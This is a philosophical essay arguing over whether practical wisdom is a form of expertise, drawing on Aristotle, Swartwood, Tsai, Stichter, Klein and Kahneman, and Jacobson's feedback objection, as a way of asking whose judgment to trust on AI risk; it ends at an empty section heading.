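# Practical wisdom as expertise in judging whether AI goes well

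## Practical wisdom, expertise and the question about AI

Practical wisdom is the understanding that lets a person reliably decide well what ought to be done, all things considered, in particular situations. Philosophers have discussed it since Aristotle, who called it *phronesis*. Some philosophers and psychologists now classify it as a form of expertise, like that of an experienced firefighter or a chess master. That classification bears on the current dispute about whether the development of artificial intelligence (AI) will go well and what to do to make it go well. An onlooker deciding whom to believe has to ask whether the better judge is the person who knows more about AI or the person who is better at weighing everything relevant.

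Asking people who know the technology does not help an onlooker much, because they disagree. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, and for most of them it was not human extinction (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Yet more than half of the researchers in another survey favor slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher whose main worry is not extinction may still want the work to slow down.

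Specialists in other fields also have a claim to be heard. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign-policy experts who they expect to have advanced AI by 2035 and how they expect the world to govern it. Almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace, but they disagreed on almost everything else. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), traced such disagreements to priors, the beliefs about the world that people hold before they look at AI. Cowen's own priors are partly that decentralized societies are robust and that intelligence plays a modest role in social affairs, while many critics of AI start from fragility and the power of pure intelligence. Neither set of priors falls within computer science, and Cowen asked who would count as an expert on which is more realistic.

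One answer is to look to polymaths. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that building AI systems and understanding their implications take different skills, so a wide-ranging historian such as Yuval Noah Harari may be better prepared than the engineers to explore those implications. It is plausible that the skills differ, but this leaves open whether wide learning makes anyone good at judging implications. Settling that question would first require a clearer idea of what the ability is.

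### Craft skill and practical wisdom in Aristotle

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins with things that could be otherwise, since nobody deliberates about anything else. These include things people make and things they do. A craft (*techne*, or "art" in W. D. Ross's translation) is a reasoned capacity to make something, and Aristotle's example is architecture. Practical wisdom is a "true and reasoned state of capacity to act" with regard to what is good or bad for human beings.

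Craft skill and practical wisdom differ in where their aims come from. Making has an end other than itself. A shipwright works toward a sound boat, and the state of the boat settles how well the work went. Good action is its own end, so there is no separate product to judge it by. Craft skill is the learned ability to achieve an aim that the craft supplies, while a practically wise person has to get the aim right as well. That person must also deliberate about the good life in general, not only about what promotes health or strength. Aristotle says people credit the Athenian statesman Pericles with practical wisdom because he could see what was good for himself and for people at large.

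He added that in a craft, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs by accident, while in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A carpenter who cuts a crooked joint on purpose still knows how to cut a straight one, but someone who knowingly treats a friend badly can't defend the act by saying they knew how to treat the friend well.

Aristotle defined cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good goals, and he concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?*, Jason Swartwood notes that on some accounts a person could know what ought to be done and still lack the virtues that would move them to do it.

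Practical wisdom also takes time. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make people healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn such particulars only through experience, which is why Aristotle thought there are young mathematicians but no young people of practical wisdom. He used a separate word, "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. Unlike practical wisdom, it doesn't include directing what should be done. Most people who follow the debate about AI have to judge what others say in this way.

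Theoretical wisdom (*sophia*), a deep grasp of how the world is, differs from practical wisdom. Aristotle credited Thales and Anaxagoras with theoretical wisdom but observed that they did not know what was to their own advantage. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, imagines a modern counterpart called Glenda, who has mastered chemistry, psychology, physics, biology and mathematics but is casually cruel and clueless about conflicts with other people. If Glenda is possible, the polymaths of the LessWrong post need something besides breadth of knowledge. Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, point out that acting well still requires a grasp of some facts about the world, as well as of which facts matter and what they imply about how to live.

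### Expertise, reputation and experience

Swartwood defines an expert as someone with a reliably superior grasp of what to do across a broad and challenging range of situations in some domain. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which an expert can be anyone whom others recognize as an authority. A chess player who has beaten only inexperienced six-year-olds is not an expert in Swartwood's sense, even if others think so. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, likewise looked for superior performance that a person can reproduce on representative tasks. For example, chess masters almost always beat recreational players, and medical specialists are far more likely than advanced medical students to diagnose a disease correctly. Both definitions presuppose success conditions, which are standards that settle whether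 a performance was good, such as checkmate in chess.

Domain knowledge is specialist knowledge of one field, such as machine learning, economics or arms control. Experts usually have a lot of it, but it does not make someone an expert in the strict sense, because a person can know a field thoroughly and still perform no better in it than a beginner.

Ericsson reports that people whom fellow professionals nominate as experts sometimes do no better than novices, even at tasks central to their work. His examples are picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts, and the last of these is uncomfortably close to the question about AI. In one study, expert auditors disagreed with one another in their assessments more than less experienced auditors did. Ericsson also cites the psychologist James Shanteau's suggestion that "experts" may not need a record of success, because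 the right image and an air of extreme self-confidence can keep clients listening even after bad outcomes.

Years of experience are not a much better sign of expertise. Ericsson, in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, describes only a weak relationship between observed performance and traditional marks of expertise such as length of experience and reputation. *The Making of an Expert* cites a study in which psychotherapists with advanced degrees and decades of practice did not get reliably better results with randomly assigned patients than novices with three months of training. Harwell and Southwick, in a review of Ericsson's approach, list the belief that reputation or experience identifies expert performers among the persistent misconceptions in the field.

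These findings are compatible with Aristotle's argument about the young, which makes experience necessary for practical wisdom. The psychologists found only that experience is not sufficient for expert performance. Their findings fit less well with another part of his case, where he advises people to heed even the unproved sayings of the old and experienced because experience has taught them to see correctly. That part is weaker, and anyone who picks a judge by age alone is relying on it.

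Superior performance also tends to stay within its domain. Chess masters remember regular chess positions far better than other people do, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Expertise*, this advantage does not carry over to other kinds of material. A machine-learning researcher's skill may therefore be of limited help with a question that involves politics and economics. The finding is also a problem for the case for practical wisdom, because philosophers mean practical wisdom to be general. Swartwood and Tiberius allow that a doctor may have medical wisdom and be quite foolish in personal life, and they reserve the unqualified word "wise" for someone who understands enough of the most important things. It is not obvious that people acquire superior performance across so broad a range.

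### Two senses of "all things considered"

Even genuine experts are qualified to answer only the questions their expertise covers. In a passage that Ericsson quotes, Socrates observed that the Athenian assembly sent for shipwrights when it had to decide about shipbuilding, and jeered at anyone else who tried to give advice. A shipwright can tell the assembly how to build warships, but whether the city should go to war is a different kind of question.

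Swartwood gives a similar example from family life. A parent discovers that their spouse arranged with their daughter's test coach for someone to raise her college admissions score artificially. The daughter is thrilled to have just been accepted by her first-choice college, and the spouse does not know that the parent has found out. A lawyer might give the parent superb advice on staying out of legal trouble, but the parent must also consider whether to tell the daughter the truth, whether to confront the spouse or protect them, what would really be good for the daughter, and whether fairness requires exposing the fraud. The lawyer takes avoiding legal trouble as the goal and works out how to achieve it, while the parent has to decide how much that goal should count against the others. The parent could therefore accept all the legal advice as correct and still reasonably act against it.

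Such a verdict, which weighs all the aims at stake, is an all-things-considered decision. Aristotle similarly distinguished deliberating well toward a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. An engineer who explains how to make an AI system more capable, or an arms-control specialist who explains how to verify a treaty, is in the same position as the lawyer.

Forecasters use the same phrase for a probability that takes in all of one's evidence, including what other people believe. This usage is common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to the beliefs of others, and an all-things-considered belief as one that allows for such deference. An independent impression may take in other people's reasons,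 but not the mere fact that they hold a view. When the idea was new, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the boundary is blurry in practice. If someone looked up a fact in an encyclopedia years ago and now only vaguely remembers doing so, it is hard to say whether the result is an impression or a belief.

The distinction matters because deference can count the same opinion twice. Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), works through an example. Adam thinks a claim 80 percent likely and Beatrice thinks it 40 percent likely. Beatrice defers halfway and moves to 60; Adam stays put. Then Charlie comes along, whose own impression is also 40 percent, and averages the three numbers on the table:

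- with Beatrice's revised figure, (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.60
- with Beatrice's own impression, (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

Charlie ends up at 60 percent because half of Beatrice's figure was already Adam's, so Adam's opinion gets half the weight in the average instead of a third. Lewis therefore suggests that people usually publish their independent impression, which helps others to aggregate opinions, and keep the all-things-considered figure mostly for private use. The same problem affects probabilities about AI. If ten researchers give similar numbers without explaining how they reached them, a reader cannot tell whether all ten worked separately or nine moved toward the tenth.

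Some forecasters do explain their adjustments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had survey evidence that the extra speed AI gives to programmers was doubling about every three and a half months. But Kokotajlo chose a median of five months, partly in deference to two researchers who thought the doubling takes longer. Another of the forecasters started from the group's model, which gave a 70 percent chance that by January 2030 the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The forecaster thought this was too confident and cut it to 60 percent, mainly to account for things the model leaves out, such as unknown obstacles. These are part of "all one's evidence" just as much as a colleague's opinion is.

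An all-things-considered decision usually needs estimates like these, but they don't settle it. The parent in Swartwood's case would want to know how likely the college is to discover the fraud. Suppose two people take everyone's views into account and both arrive at Irving's figure of about a 50 percent chance of disaster. One may conclude that all work on smarter-than-human AI has to stop, and the other that a halt in one country would only let a less careful rival take the lead. They still have to work out what a halt would achieve and how much each of its drawbacks should count.

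## The argument that practical wisdom is an expert skill

In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013), Swartwood argued that real people can be reliably better than others at this kind of weighing. On this view, practical wisdom is the same kind of achievement as the decision-making skill of an expert firefighter or military tactician. The argument combines a philosophical claim about what wisdom is with psychological findings about how experts decide.

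### What a wise person understands

Deciding how to live, all things considered, is hard in two ways. Swartwood calls it a domain of complex choice, where the factors that make a decision good are many and varied and interact in complicated ways, and where people have limited time and mental resources to sort through them. It is also a domain of challenging performance, because carrying out the decision takes sustained coordination of behavior, feelings and motives, which doesn't come naturally and requires a lot of practice. Someone who has worked out that they should criticize a volatile colleague calmly still has to stay calm while doing it. Chess is complex but not challenging in this sense, since a player who has found a good move can easily make it.

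Neither claim depends on a particular ethical theory. Utilitarians and Kantians also accept that good moral decisions take experience and judgment, and that memorizing principles is not enough.

To do well in such a domain, a person needs to understand how to conduct themselves in it, which Swartwood analyzes as an ability to grasp two kinds of reasons. A success reason is a reason to do something because it would achieve or help achieve the domain's goals. An expert dog trainer, for example, sees that a dog reluctant to meet people's eyes should get treats for making eye contact. A self-regulative reason is a reason to do something to overcome an obstacle in oneself. The trainer can tell when their own fear or fatigue will be a problem with an especially testy dog, and knows how to manage it. The grasp of these reasons has to be accurate, cover a wide range of situations and not depend on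 luck.

Wisdom is this understanding applied to all-things-considered decisions. Swartwood imagines Tamika, whose friend has lied to her. Tamika already cares about honesty and about her friend, but she could act on either commitment in many ways, so the commitments alone are not enough for her to decide what to do. Because she is wise, she recognizes that keeping communication honest is what matters here, and that she should confront her friend gently but straightforwardly.

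Swartwood does not expect anyone to get every such case right. He distinguishes perfect wisdom from real-world wisdom, an approximation of it that at least some people could hope to reach. Following the philosopher John McDowell, he holds that a perfectly wise person would feel no temptation to do the wrong thing. Such a person would not have to suppress an urge to tell a racist joke, because the joke would not appeal to them. Real people do have such urges, so their wisdom has to include knowing how to handle them.

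### How experts decide

The psychological half of the argument starts from the recognition-primed decision model, which researchers developed by studying expert firefighters. Stichter notes in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* that many of the subjects were fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire. According to the model, a commander usually notices certain cues, recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and immediately thinks of an action that has worked in such situations, without listing and comparing options. If there is time, the commander may check the idea before giving the order. If the situation resembles nothing in memory, the commander has to reason out a response from past experience.

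Researchers have since confirmed the model in chess, military tactics, physics problem-solving and grain inspection, among other fields. Experts who decide this way do reliably better than non-experts, although they don't always find the best option.

Swartwood derives three abilities from the model:

- Intuitive ability lets an expert identify what to do quickly and without conscious thought, as when a chess master sees a good move immediately.
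- Deliberative ability is the capacity to search for and evaluate options slowly and consciously. The chess master uses it to test whether the first move that came to mind is really the best, or to find a move in an unfamiliar position.
- Meta-cognitive ability is knowing when to rely on intuition and when to deliberate. A commander uses it on noticing that a fire is not behaving like the earlier fires it resembles, and that the first idea may therefore be wrong.

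He adds two more from general research on expertise:

- Self-regulative ability is knowing how to manage one's surroundings, behavior, emotions and motives so as to carry out a decision. Expert volleyball players, for instance, set themselves goals for a match and adjust their mental and physical performance as they play.
- Self-cultivation ability is knowing how to arrange one's practice and experience so that the other abilities improve over the years. A pianist who keeps stumbling over one kind of passage and plans months of practice around it is exercising this ability.

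The evidence for self-regulation is weaker than the evidence for the abilities drawn from firefighting and chess. Swartwood acknowledges that research on self-regulation in experts is fairly new, and the evidence he cites comes from music, writing and sports. He infers that experts need self-regulation in every domain of challenging performance, because he thinks the best explanation for why experts in those three fields need it is that body, feelings and motives are difficult to coordinate. The inference is reasonable, but nobody had tested it on decisions about how to live.

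Swartwood gives two reasons to think that human beings need this form of understanding and cannot decide well by reasoning alone or by intuition alone. First, the same abilities appear across many different fields. Second, they fit the limits of human thinking. In a complex domain, too many factors interact for anyone to reason through all of them, so people need some automatic way of responding. Automatic responses are fast but less accurate, so people also need to be able to correct them, and to know when correction will help and when it will get in the way.

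### Three premises and two conclusions

With these pieces in place, the core argument is short:

1. In a domain of complex choice and challenging performance, a real person's understanding of how to act will very probably consist of the five abilities.
2. Wisdom is an understanding of how to act in a domain of that kind.
3. Expert decision-making skill is simply the possession of the five abilities.

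Premises 1 and 2 together imply that wisdom in real people very probably consists of the five abilities. Adding premise 3 gives the second conclusion, that wisdom is an expert decision-making skill. Swartwood states this conclusion without qualification, but it depends on the first, so it too is very probable at most.

Premises 1 and 3 are empirical, so better research on experts could overturn them. Premise 2 is philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports that Swartwood separates the two kinds of premise on the grounds that wisdom is a normative ideal and empirical research alone cannot give an adequate account of it. A psychologist can find out how people decide, but needs a philosophical argument to show that a way of deciding is wise.

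Premise 1 is the most open to challenge of the three because it generalizes from fields such as firefighting and chess, where researchers could tell who the experts were, to decisions about how to live, where it is much harder to tell. The argument also describes only the form that wisdom would take in a person who had it, so someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that anybody reliably decides well about how to live. To show that people can become wise, Swartwood must also show that they can get the kind of practice that produces experts when they make all-things-considered decisions. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson has denied that people get the feedback such practice requires.

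### Tsai's shorter argument

Cheng-hung Tsai defends a similar view in *Wisdom* with what he calls the General Argument. Its premises are that a person is wise if and only if they know how to live well, and that knowing how to live well is the same as having skill, or expertise, in living well. Its conclusion is that a person is wise if and only if they have this skill.

Tsai treats the first premise as a stipulation about what "wisdom" means, and most philosophers of wisdom would accept something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a consensus that wise people have some superior grasp of how to live well, though theorists disagree about whether this grasp is justified belief, knowledge or understanding.

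The second premise takes a position in an older debate about what it is to know how to do something. Intellectualists think that knowing how to swim means knowing certain truths about swimming, while anti-intellectualists, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, think it is a capacity or skill. The premise sounds anti-intellectualist, but Tsai points out that more sophisticated intellectualists could also accept it. He imagines a person who knows every fact about swimming that the Olympic champion Michael Phelps knows but cannot move through water. That person is not a swimmer, though they might be an expert at teaching others to swim.

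By the same reasoning, Tsai requires a wise person to be reliably successful at living well. This would exclude someone who gives excellent advice but whose own life is a mess, even though many people go to a wise person for advice. The condition allows for bad luck, because a skill makes success reliable without guaranteeing it.

The General Argument is easier to follow than Swartwood's but less informative, because it leaves out what the skill consists of. Tsai adds this by restating Swartwood's argument in the same two steps, with the five abilities as components of the skill.

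He also separates three things that people might mean by "wisdom is a skill":

- The identity thesis is that wisdom and skill are the same thing. This is too strong, because it would make every instance of skill an instance of wisdom, including skill at bricklaying.
- The analogy thesis is that wisdom resembles skill. Tsai finds this too weak, because a resemblance does not establish what kind of thing wisdom is. Plato compared the soul to a city in the *Republic*, and it doesn't follow that the soul is a sort of city.
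- The species thesis is that wisdom is one kind of skill. This is the thesis that Tsai defends.

Swartwood also comes close to the species thesis, that wisdom is a kind of skill, since he claims that wisdom is the same type of achievement as other expert skills, though not exactly the same achievement. The choice of thesis affects how much we can learn about wisdom from research on experts. If wisdom is a kind of skill, whatever is true of all skills is true of wisdom, whereas a mere analogy would require separate evidence for each similarity.

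The species thesis also makes some objections easy to answer, because every kind of skill has features that other kinds lack. Stichter points out in *Virtue as a Skill* that musical performance is a matter of skill even though not every skill involves music. Swartwood similarly argues that critics must find a real difference between wisdom and expert skill, and then show that it makes wisdom a different type of achievement or gives it different component abilities.

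### Unused skills and bad ends

Motivation may be one such difference. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that a person can have a skill without acting on it, but cannot have an intellectual virtue such as wisdom without acting on it. *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (Stichter 2015) discusses three kinds of case that seem to support this. A tennis player who makes only a half-hearted effort is no less skilled. A surgeon who operates purely for money can be an expert surgeon, and a chess master who deliberately loses a game for an illegal bet is still a chess master. By contrast, someone who makes only half-hearted attempts at kindness, acts kindly only for gain, or sometimes chooses to be cruel isn't fully kind.

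Part of Stichter's reply is that nobody becomes an expert without strong motivation. By common estimates, expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours of practice, and the skill declines if the person stops working at it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the three cases, because someone can spend ten years becoming an expert and then choose not to try on a given day. Stichter therefore adds that people judge performers as well as performances. A surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations for the fees may perform them with great skill, but is a bad doctor. Commitment to the aims of medicine is part of being a good doctor, just as commitment to other people's welfare is part of being kind.

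A critic could answer that the greedy surgeon's skill is still intact, and that the objection was about skill. In *Aristotle and Expertise*, Birondo responds that the surgeon lacks full expertise. Birondo describes a prosecutor whose procedural violations cause a mistrial, so that a war criminal goes free. Learning that the prosecutor did this on purpose would not restore anyone's confidence in the prosecutor's expertise. Birondo calls the mere ability to produce a result "anemic" skill, and reserves "expertise" for that ability combined with the right motivation and a practical intelligence specific to the field.

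This is also how Birondo tries to answer the philosopher John Hacker-Wright, who rejected the skill view in 2015. By Birondo's account, Hacker-Wright objected that the ethical virtues differ sharply from other skills. The differences are sharp if those skills are anemic ones, but they shrink if the comparison is with physicians and lawyers who care about what their professions are for.

But Birondo acknowledges that this defense weakens one reason for comparing virtue with skill, which was the hope of learning from psychology how people acquire virtue. That hope looks optimistic if psychologists have studied only the anemic kind of skill. Swartwood's premises 1 and 3 depend on their studies. The more one adds to the concept of expertise to make it resemble wisdom, the less one can learn about it from those studies.

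Swartwood's own replies stay closer to the research. He could say that wisdom is expert skill plus the motivation to use it, or that a wise person's judgments, unlike other experts' judgments, necessarily motivate. He prefers to say that expertise already involves shaping one's motives. A firefighter decides well partly because practice has trained their fear and concern to respond in ways that help. None of these replies would require changing the five abilities.

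Swartwood concedes that experts and wise people differ in how they can use what they know. An expert firefighter could use that knowledge to set destructive fires, but nobody can use wisdom for the wrong goals and still count as wise. He traces the difference to the range of goals each ability covers. A firefighter's skill covers only certain goals, so the firefighter can exercise it well while getting everything else wrong. Wisdom is the ability to make all-things-considered decisions, which take in every goal, so a person who decides in pursuit of the wrong goal has failed to exercise it.

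That is a good answer to the objection, but it makes wise judges harder to identify. Swartwood accepts that someone devoted to self-promotion could, through practice, develop intuitive, deliberative, meta-cognitive, self-regulative and self-cultivation abilities that serve that aim very well. He calls such a person merely clever. An observer who looked only for the five abilities could not tell this person from a wise one. The observer would also have to judge whether the person's aims were good, which takes some of the wisdom the observer is looking for.

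### Whether wise people can explain their decisions

Philosophers who compare virtue with skill also disagree about whether experts must be able to explain what they do. Julia Annas thinks they must. According to Stichter, she follows Plato in separating skills from knacks, which people can pick up by watching others or by trial and error. A skill, on this view, has teachable intellectual content, so a skilled person can justify particular decisions by appealing to its general principles. If wisdom is a skill in this sense, a wise person can always say why a decision was right.

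Stichter, in *Ethical Expertise* (2007), rejected Annas's version of the skill model, partly because experts often rely on intuition and cannot articulate their reasons. A chess master may only be able to say that a move looked right. When experts do explain their decisions, their explanations often don't match their observed behavior. Patricia Benner studied nurses with a record of saving lives in emergencies and found that they often could not fully explain how they had known what to do. Others in the hospital assumed this meant the nurses lacked knowledge, and took their judgments less seriously than doctors'.

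We can also distinguish skills from knacks without Annas's requirement. Stichter suggests using Ryle's distinction instead, between abilities that people exercise in nearly the same way every time, such as tying shoelaces, and abilities that they exercise in indefinitely many ways. Nursing is clearly the second kind, regardless of how well nurses can explain what they do.

Swartwood argues that Annas and Stichter are each right about part of wisdom. He objects that Stichter's 2007 article relied on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose account of expertise drew on skills like driving, when it should have relied on studies of complex choices. In those studies, experts use intuition but also deliberate, both to test their intuitions and to deal with new situations. Wise people also need to reflect, because otherwise they could hardly find out whether their decisions add up to a life that is going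 well. This reflection produces rough principles about which sorts of action are kind or just, so wise people can give some reasons for their decisions, although they can't usually deduce them from principles. Stichter's later chapter also gives both intuition and deliberation important roles in expertise, so he and Swartwood no longer disagree much about this.

Tsai instead holds that a wise person has a practical skill of living and a second skill of explaining the first.

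Swartwood's evidence shows that experts deliberate, but not that they can accurately report why they decided as they did. The mismatched explanations suggest that they often can't. So when someone is choosing between advisers, the most fluent explanation may not come from the best judge. The nurses' patients had survived, which at least gave another way to assess the nurses' judgment.

### Whether a skill can question its own aim

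The most serious objection comes from Aristotle's point that a craft supplies its own aim and practical wisdom does not. Swartwood answers that the contrast is smaller than it looks, because at the most general level the wise person also has a given aim, which is to live well, or flourish. The difficulty is working out what flourishing requires in a particular case. Suppose a woman discovers that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful. She wants to be kind to him, but she has to decide whether it is kinder to spare him the truth or to tell him gently because he would not want to be deceived.

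Firefighters face a similar problem because their general aim of fighting fires well includes protecting the crew and residents, saving property and putting out the fire, and these goals can conflict. A commander who has to choose between getting someone to safety and getting the fire under control is deciding what it means to fight this fire well. So in Swartwood's view, experts also deliberate about ends.

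Stichter replies that the commander's goals are still fixed, even though there are several. The commander has to balance them but doesn't have to ask whether they are worth pursuing. Stichter describes an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on the way to a match and stops to help, knowing she will miss it. She has judged well, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. His other example is a person who could work hard at deceptive advertising, become an expert and be fully committed to its aims. If that person also became practically wise, they would realize that they shouldn't be doing it at all.

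Birondo objects that even a single fixed aim can leave much to work out. Medicine aims at health, but when a patient with incurable suffering makes a competent, uncoerced request to come off life support, the physician has to ask whether granting it is what pursuing health means in this case. Tsai goes further and argues that experts can and should deliberate about the final ends of their fields.

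The physician example shows that expertise involves more than finding means to a settled end. But the physician can answer Birondo's question from within medicine, whereas the tennis player had to compare tennis with something outside it. Birondo accepts that expertise doesn't require the kind of reflection Stichter has in mind, which is about how a practice fits into a good life as a whole.

Still, his examples may not be enough to support his conclusion. They show that skill at tennis or advertising is not wisdom, but anyone who thinks wisdom is a separate kind of skill already accepts that. Making all-things-considered decisions includes weighing a tennis match against helping an injured stranger, much as a commander's job includes weighing the crew's safety against the residents'. It is still disputed whether people can be reliably good at such broad comparisons.

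Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom* (2023), tries to show how people can reason about what to do, using a controversy from Mohandas Gandhi's ashram. A maimed calf lay in agony, and a surgeon judged it beyond help. After deliberating with others, Gandhi had it put down by injection. Critics who shared his commitment to nonviolence were outraged, and one insisted that nobody has a right to take life. Gandhi tested this principle against other cases. It would forbid people to use disinfectants, harvest vegetables or stop an armed man who was killing everyone he met. Gandhi could not believe that all these acts were wrong, so he rejected the principle and worked out a narrower one, on which harm is permissible when it is selfless and necessary to protect those in one's care or to stay alive. He could then apply it to the harder question of what to do about the monkeys threatening the ashram's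 fruit and vegetables.

Swartwood calls this process case-based critical reflection, and he doesn't assume that Gandhi's decisions were wise. The example shows that people who share a value can reason carefully about what it requires. But a critic who sincerely thought it wrong to kill even the armed man would have had no reason to give up the absolute principle. This kind of reflection can make a person's judgments more consistent, but if the judgments about particular cases are mistaken, the principle they support will be too.

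### What Stichter thinks wisdom is

Stichter also compares good character with expertise, but his view differs from Swartwood's. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, he argues that virtues such as kindness and courage are practical skills with a moral subject matter. He argues that, unlike other skills, they also require practical wisdom, which is a grasp of what helps or harms people and of how different pursuits combine into a good life. A chess player, for example, can be expert and committed without asking what place chess should have in a life.

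On this view, virtue is skillful behavior guided by practical wisdom. That doesn't imply that the wisdom is also a skill, and Stichter argues that it isn't. He thinks that most of what Swartwood calls wisdom is ordinary expertise in acting well. The rest is knowledge of what matters and how much, and he borrows an account of it from the philosopher Susan Wolf. Knowing the value of physical safety means knowing what is worth fighting for, which may also require knowing the value of money, friendship and much else. All the virtues therefore draw on a single body of knowledge. People acquire this knowledge gradually through experience, as they do skills, but Stichter doesn't think this makes it a skill.

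Stichter adds that such knowledge has to include an awareness of power. People usually absorb their conception of the good life from their society, and it may serve some members of that society better than others. He cites Nancy Snow's observation that those who held mistaken ideas about what was good for women and for enslaved people often profited from the mistakes. Someone could therefore become very good at living by their community's standards and still need wisdom to see what is wrong with those standards.

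Stichter appears to have kept to this position in his 2018 book, *The Skillfulness of Virtue*. According to Birondo, the book treats practical wisdom as the addition that distinguishes ethical skills from all others. Tsai cites it for the claim that wisdom is not a skill because its goal is vague or contentious. Tsai replies that virtue has the same ultimate goal, living a good life, so either both virtue and wisdom can be skills or neither can.

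Stichter can answer this because he models individual virtues, rather than virtue as a whole, on skills. Comforting a friend has a fairly definite goal, and a person can often see within minutes whether it helped. The goal of making the right decision all things considered is much vaguer, and Stichter doubts that anyone could get accurate enough feedback on such decisions to improve.

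## Whether all-things-considered judgment can be learned from feedback

Stichter's doubt is partly a question for psychologists, who have studied where practice produces skill rather than just confidence. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman worked on this question together for several years. Klein had studied the fireground commanders on whom the recognition-primed decision model is based and admired expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

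### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse who senses from certain cues that a newborn is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who recognizes a dog.

On this view, intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal."

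Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues the nurses were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price, so traders can't learn to predict rises from public information, however long they practice.

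A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good bets pay off in the long run, and players can learn to recognize them.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether they meet the two conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone evaluating a judgment to ask how predictable the environment is and what chance the judge has had to learn its regularities.

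### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also be quick, plentiful and misleading. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and timely, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, the work of a meteorologist. She knows a lot about how weather systems develop, has current data, and soon finds out whether her forecast was right.

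The standard example of a wicked environment is a New York hospital in the early 20th century. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician there who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were obvious. He made the diagnosis by feeling patients' tongues, and he was invariably right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Each confirmed diagnosis made him more confident in his method.

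Something similar happens in ordinary life. If you smile at an acquaintance who smiles back, you may conclude that they like you, though they might not have smiled if you hadn't. You also can't see what would have happened if you had acted differently.

Hogarth and colleagues explain such errors by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. They imagine a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never sees how the low scorers would have done. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their good performance will make the test look better than it is. A systematic mismatch like this makes the environment wicked. More cases may not help, and the manager could hire this way for decades without discovering the problem. Random error doesn't make an environment wicked, because the two settings still roughly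 match.

### Jacobson's objection

Daniel Jacobson argued in 2005 that decisions about how to live, all things considered, never come with the feedback that a skill requires. He accepts that people can learn a single virtue such as kindness in the way they learn a skill. His doubt is about the ability to decide what to do when kindness, honesty and loyalty seem to conflict. Swartwood (2013), in *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, restates the objection with three premises:

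1. Wisdom is an expert skill only if practice and experience give at least some people a significant chance of developing it.
2. They have that chance only if a person can somehow get sufficient feedback on the quality of their all-things-considered decisions.
3. Nobody can get sufficient feedback on the quality of such decisions.

It follows that wisdom is not an expert skill.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, and a player who keeps making bad moves keeps losing. Someone who must decide whether to keep silent about a friend's wrongdoing at work or speak up, which could get the friend fired, afterward feels guilt or relief and meets praise or anger from other people. This feedback arrives fast, but it isn't success-conducive, meaning that it doesn't track whether the decision was good. A person whose family always put loyalty first may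 feel guilty about speaking up even if it was the right thing to do. As Jacobson puts it, "people regret decisions that turn out badly according to their own criteria." Social approval has the same defect, because a whole culture can care about the wrong things. Swartwood compares the learner's position to trying to master chess by listening only to what the audience shouts.

Jacobson claims only that practice won't make anyone reliably good at finding correct answers to questions like the one about the friend at work. Such answers may exist, so the objection doesn't depend on moral relativism.

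### Replies that Swartwood rejects

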